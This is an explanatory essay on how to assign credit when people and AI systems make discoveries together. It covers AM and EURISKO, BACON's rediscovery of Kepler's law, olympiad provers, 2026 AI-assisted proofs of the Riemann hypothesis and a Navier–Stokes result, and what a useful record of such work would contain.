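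The ratings describe the questions and do not depend on which other systems have taken the test, so they stay the same as models improve. But they are a language model's judgements, based on rubrics that people wrote, and a mistaken rating would distort every system's profile in the same way.

A profile shows what a system can do but not how it gained those abilities. A model that learned chemistry from textbooks and a model that reads a chemist's instructions from a skill file could have the same level of scientific knowledge in their profiles. An evaluator could measure the second model with and without the file, and the change in its profile would show which abilities the file supplies. This would be more informative than a change in a single score, but it is still an ablation and has the same limits as any other.

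Stored answers are a greater threat to the prediction, because if a model had memorised much of the benchmark, its profile would overestimate its performance on new questions.

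## Who has solved the problem when people and an AI system work together?

An evaluator can run an AI agent on a hundred questions with and without its tools and compare the scores. A discovery has no score, people usually make it only once, and hardly anyone repeats the work with one contributor missing. Outsiders therefore depend on accounts of the work to learn what the AI system did, and most of those accounts are written by the people who took part.

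### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished a program called AM that explored elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next and what counts as interesting. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it did not prove anything. Lenat wrote in 1977 that a human user monitored the program and seldom intervened.

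Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the techniques of Lenat's program AM "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They argued that Lenat's description did not match the program, and that some key steps relied on code written specially for them. A person also had to interpret the output, by recognising a structure that AM had built as the numbers.

Lenat replied the same year with John Seely Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They named the heuristics as AM's source of power, but they also credited the programming language, Lisp. In Lisp, a short definition tests whether two lists are equal: either both are empty, or their first items are equal and the remaining items are equal too. Suppose the program deletes the part about first items. The lists (a, b) and (c, d) now pass, because this small deletion has turned the test for equality into a test for equal length, which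 leads to the idea of number.

Short Lisp definitions are so close to mathematics that small changes to them often produce another meaningful concept. This is a reply to the suspicion that AM's results were an illusion, but it means part of the credit belongs to the person who chose Lisp and wrote the starting definitions. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, thought the real fault was that nobody had done the follow-up experiments, and he called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure". Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

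AM could not invent new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a successor that could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. Its best-known success was in the war game Traveller. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that players at the 1981 championship in San Mateo, California, had to design a fleet on a budget of an imaginary trillion credits, and that a single ship involved some fifty factors, such as armour, fuel and weapons. EURISKO simulated battles between possible fleets and revised its designs. Its fleet won, and after the organisers changed the rules for 1982, Lenat and EURISKO won again.

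Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. About every twelve hours of computing, he had gone through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He said the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he spotted some that it had not recognized as important and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of its computing time.

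The claim that neither Lenat nor EURISKO could have won alone is more useful than the 60/40 split. If it is true, a rule such as the Shapley value would divide the credit equally, so the percentages can only be Lenat's impression of how much each had done. The claim is plausible but untested, because he never entered a fleet that EURISKO had designed without his weeding.

### Kepler's two columns

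BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. One of its rediscoveries was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, $D$, to the time it takes to go round, $P$. Three imaginary planets with convenient numbers are enough to show the method:

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
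|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON uses a few general heuristics. When two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and when one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. $D$ and $P$ rise together, so it computes $D/P$. $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so it multiplies them and gets $D^2/P$. $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies these and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet.

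David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had already done the hard part by giving BACON only the columns of distances and periods. Kepler did not know that these were the quantities he needed, and he spent years on other ideas, including a scheme in which the orbits fitted around the five regular solids.

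BACON's designers could reply that they were modelling one stage of discovery, and that scientists also inherit their variables. Kepler had the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations and Copernicus's arrangement of the planets. Simon also had some evidence that people find laws in much the same way. In an experiment he published with Yulin Qin in 1990, 14 students received the planetary figures without being told what they were, and four found the law.

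The experiment supports both sides. The students' methods resembled BACON's, but if four people out of 14 can find the law in one laboratory session, finding a formula from given columns of data cannot be what took Kepler so long. Adding irrelevant columns would not make the test much fairer, since 20 columns contain only 190 pairs and a computer can try them all, whereas Kepler had no list of columns. BACON deserves credit for finding a formula, but the claim that it rediscovered Kepler's law is too strong unless it adds that BACON was given the columns.

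### Olympiad problems in Lean and in English

People also translated problems by hand for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

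A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the official problems in ordinary language, wrote proofs in prose and kept to the contestants' time limit. Each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

Somebody who knows Lean can translate a problem without any idea how to solve it, while choosing distance and period as the only two columns of BACON's data takes most of the insight. Problems that ask for a value are an exception, because a Lean statement normally includes the answer to be proved, but DeepMind left AlphaProof to find those answers itself.

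The 2025 results show that a system can do without the translation, but they came from different systems, so they do not show that AlphaProof could have. The newer systems also had help. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems, the kind of built-in knowledge a coach gives a contestant.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and, unlike Olympiad problems, had no known solution until November 2026. It states that all the zeta function's zeros (the points where it equals 0) in a certain strip lie on one line. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

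Anthropic's Claude had worked on it earlier in the year, and in August the company released a partial result about the share of zeros that must lie on the line. The paper names Claude as its author and attributes the argument to it. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, "posed the problem and guided the investigation", and the mathematicians Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself.

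The word "guided" is vague about how much the people contributed. According to Scientific American, which relied on Anthropic's blog post, they did little more than tell Claude to keep going and to believe in itself. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to check its approaches.

Alpöge claims a much larger part in the November proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his announcement. The announcement starts from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the problem. That method needs a function that is zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge writes that he was already combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and steered the work to the full-scale situation that resembled it. From there, he says, "Claude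 far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof builds a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates one more repetition of the zero, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. It suggested $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, and that his description of those parts paraphrases a summary by Claude.

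The idea also had a source outside the collaboration. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a determinant that OpenAI had announced, which he recognised as a form of Stepanov's method.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. The August attempt comes closest to testing this. Claude did not prove the hypothesis then, with encouragement alone, but did so three months later with Alpöge directing it. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's determinant appeared in between, and Alpöge may have had a stronger model or more computing power. He probably made the difference in November, but a later model might not need him.

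### What a proof checker leaves open

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein tested it on computers at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. He also explains why the Lean statements mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. A person has to confirm this because a checker would also accept a valid proof of a different statement.

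A proof checker determines whether a proof is correct by testing whether each line follows from earlier lines under fixed rules. The result is the same whether a person wrote the line, a model generated it or somebody copied it from a colleague. The proof files do not record why anyone tried a particular step, so they are not evidence of who had the idea.

They do not supply understanding either. Experts could not make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but his version of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

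Credit for a correct proof can be disputed, as it was with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September an internal model proved that solutions to these fluid-flow equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

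The method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a strategy radically different from what most mathematicians were trying. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on it, as did Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had announced solutions to related problems 12 hours earlier. Axios also describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether it is safe to use the companies' tools for such work. Scientific American notes that OpenAI has denied the allegations. The Lean certificate doesn't support either side, because it verifies only that the proof is correct.

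Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute waits at least two years after publication and then considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. If so, it may include the people who published those insights in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore share a prize for a proof they did not write. If the institute cannot decide on attribution, it may award nothing.

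Mathematicians disagreed about credit before AI was involved. Grigori Perelman refused the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture, objecting that the institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) keeps the slow procedure for the Riemann proof, because the institute wants broad acceptance to come from understanding the proof as well as from its correctness.

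### Questions that settle the credit

Four questions about who did what cover most of these disputes, and they have different answers in each case:

| Case | Who chose the problem? | Who put it into usable form? | Who supplied the decisive idea? | Who or what checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO at Traveller | Lenat | Lenat | EURISKO, with Lenat's selection | The tournament |
| BACON and Kepler's law | Researchers | Researchers | Largely whoever chose the columns | Comparison with the known law |
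| AlphaProof, 2024 | The Olympiad | People who knew Lean | AlphaProof | Lean and human markers |
| Claude's August result | Sumner | Claude | Claude | Lean, Furman and Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by their strategy | These two and OpenAI's agents | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude, after OpenAI's determinant | Lean, run by several people |

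The most important question is whether the result would have come without each contribution, but the answer is not enough to settle who solved the problem. Hardly anyone would have believed Alpöge's proof without the proof checker Lean, and OpenAI's agents could not have run without millions of dollars of computing. Yet nobody would say that Lean or the computing solved the problem.

It also helps to ask how many other people could have made the same contribution. Anyone could have asked a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so choosing that problem earns almost no credit. In AM's case, deciding what was worth exploring was much of the achievement. Many people could have translated the Olympiad problems, but very few could have seen that OpenAI's determinant suggested a connection to the primes. By this standard, Alpöge deserves a large share of the credit, and so does Claude, since Alpöge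 says he could not have done the later parts himself.

Some mathematicians reject the idea that a machine can share the credit for a solution. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands have signed since June 2026, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, thought it right that no human got the credit when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in the plane, though he noted that the model had used difficult mathematics by humans.

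David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and taking responsibility for mistakes. A language model can fill only some of these. The Anthropic paper from August sensibly separates them, crediting Claude with the argument and making two people responsible for it. The names on a paper are generally a poor guide to who solved the problem, because for comparable work OpenAI names the company as the author, Anthropic names the model and Google DeepMind names its researchers.

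### A record that outsiders can use

Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it the contributor understands. That is a good start, but it would not have answered the questions above about Sumner's guidance or the Navier–Stokes proof. For that, a record of the work would need to contain:

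- every message that people sent to the system, with dates, so that readers can tell a mathematical suggestion from encouragement;
- the model, its software and the material it could consult, including unpublished work and other laboratories' results;
- the failed attempts, the number of agents and the cost, since a success after one try and a success after 650 mean different things;
- who noticed that an output was important, which was Lenat's role and is easy to leave out;
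- who confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem, and which parts of the proof a person can explain.

If the work is cheap enough to repeat, the best additional evidence is a second run from the same starting point without the expert's suggestions. That should be feasible for a few weeks of conversation with one model, but it is not when a run costs $10 million, so the conversation logs are then the main evidence.

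Companies have reasons to keep such logs private, and mathematicians may not want to publish their wrong turns. An independent referee could read the logs in confidence and report only on the disputed points, but only if someone has kept them. Alpöge could date his steps only because he asked Claude to search for them afterwards. Nobody can now check how many of EURISKO's heuristics Lenat threw away in 1981.
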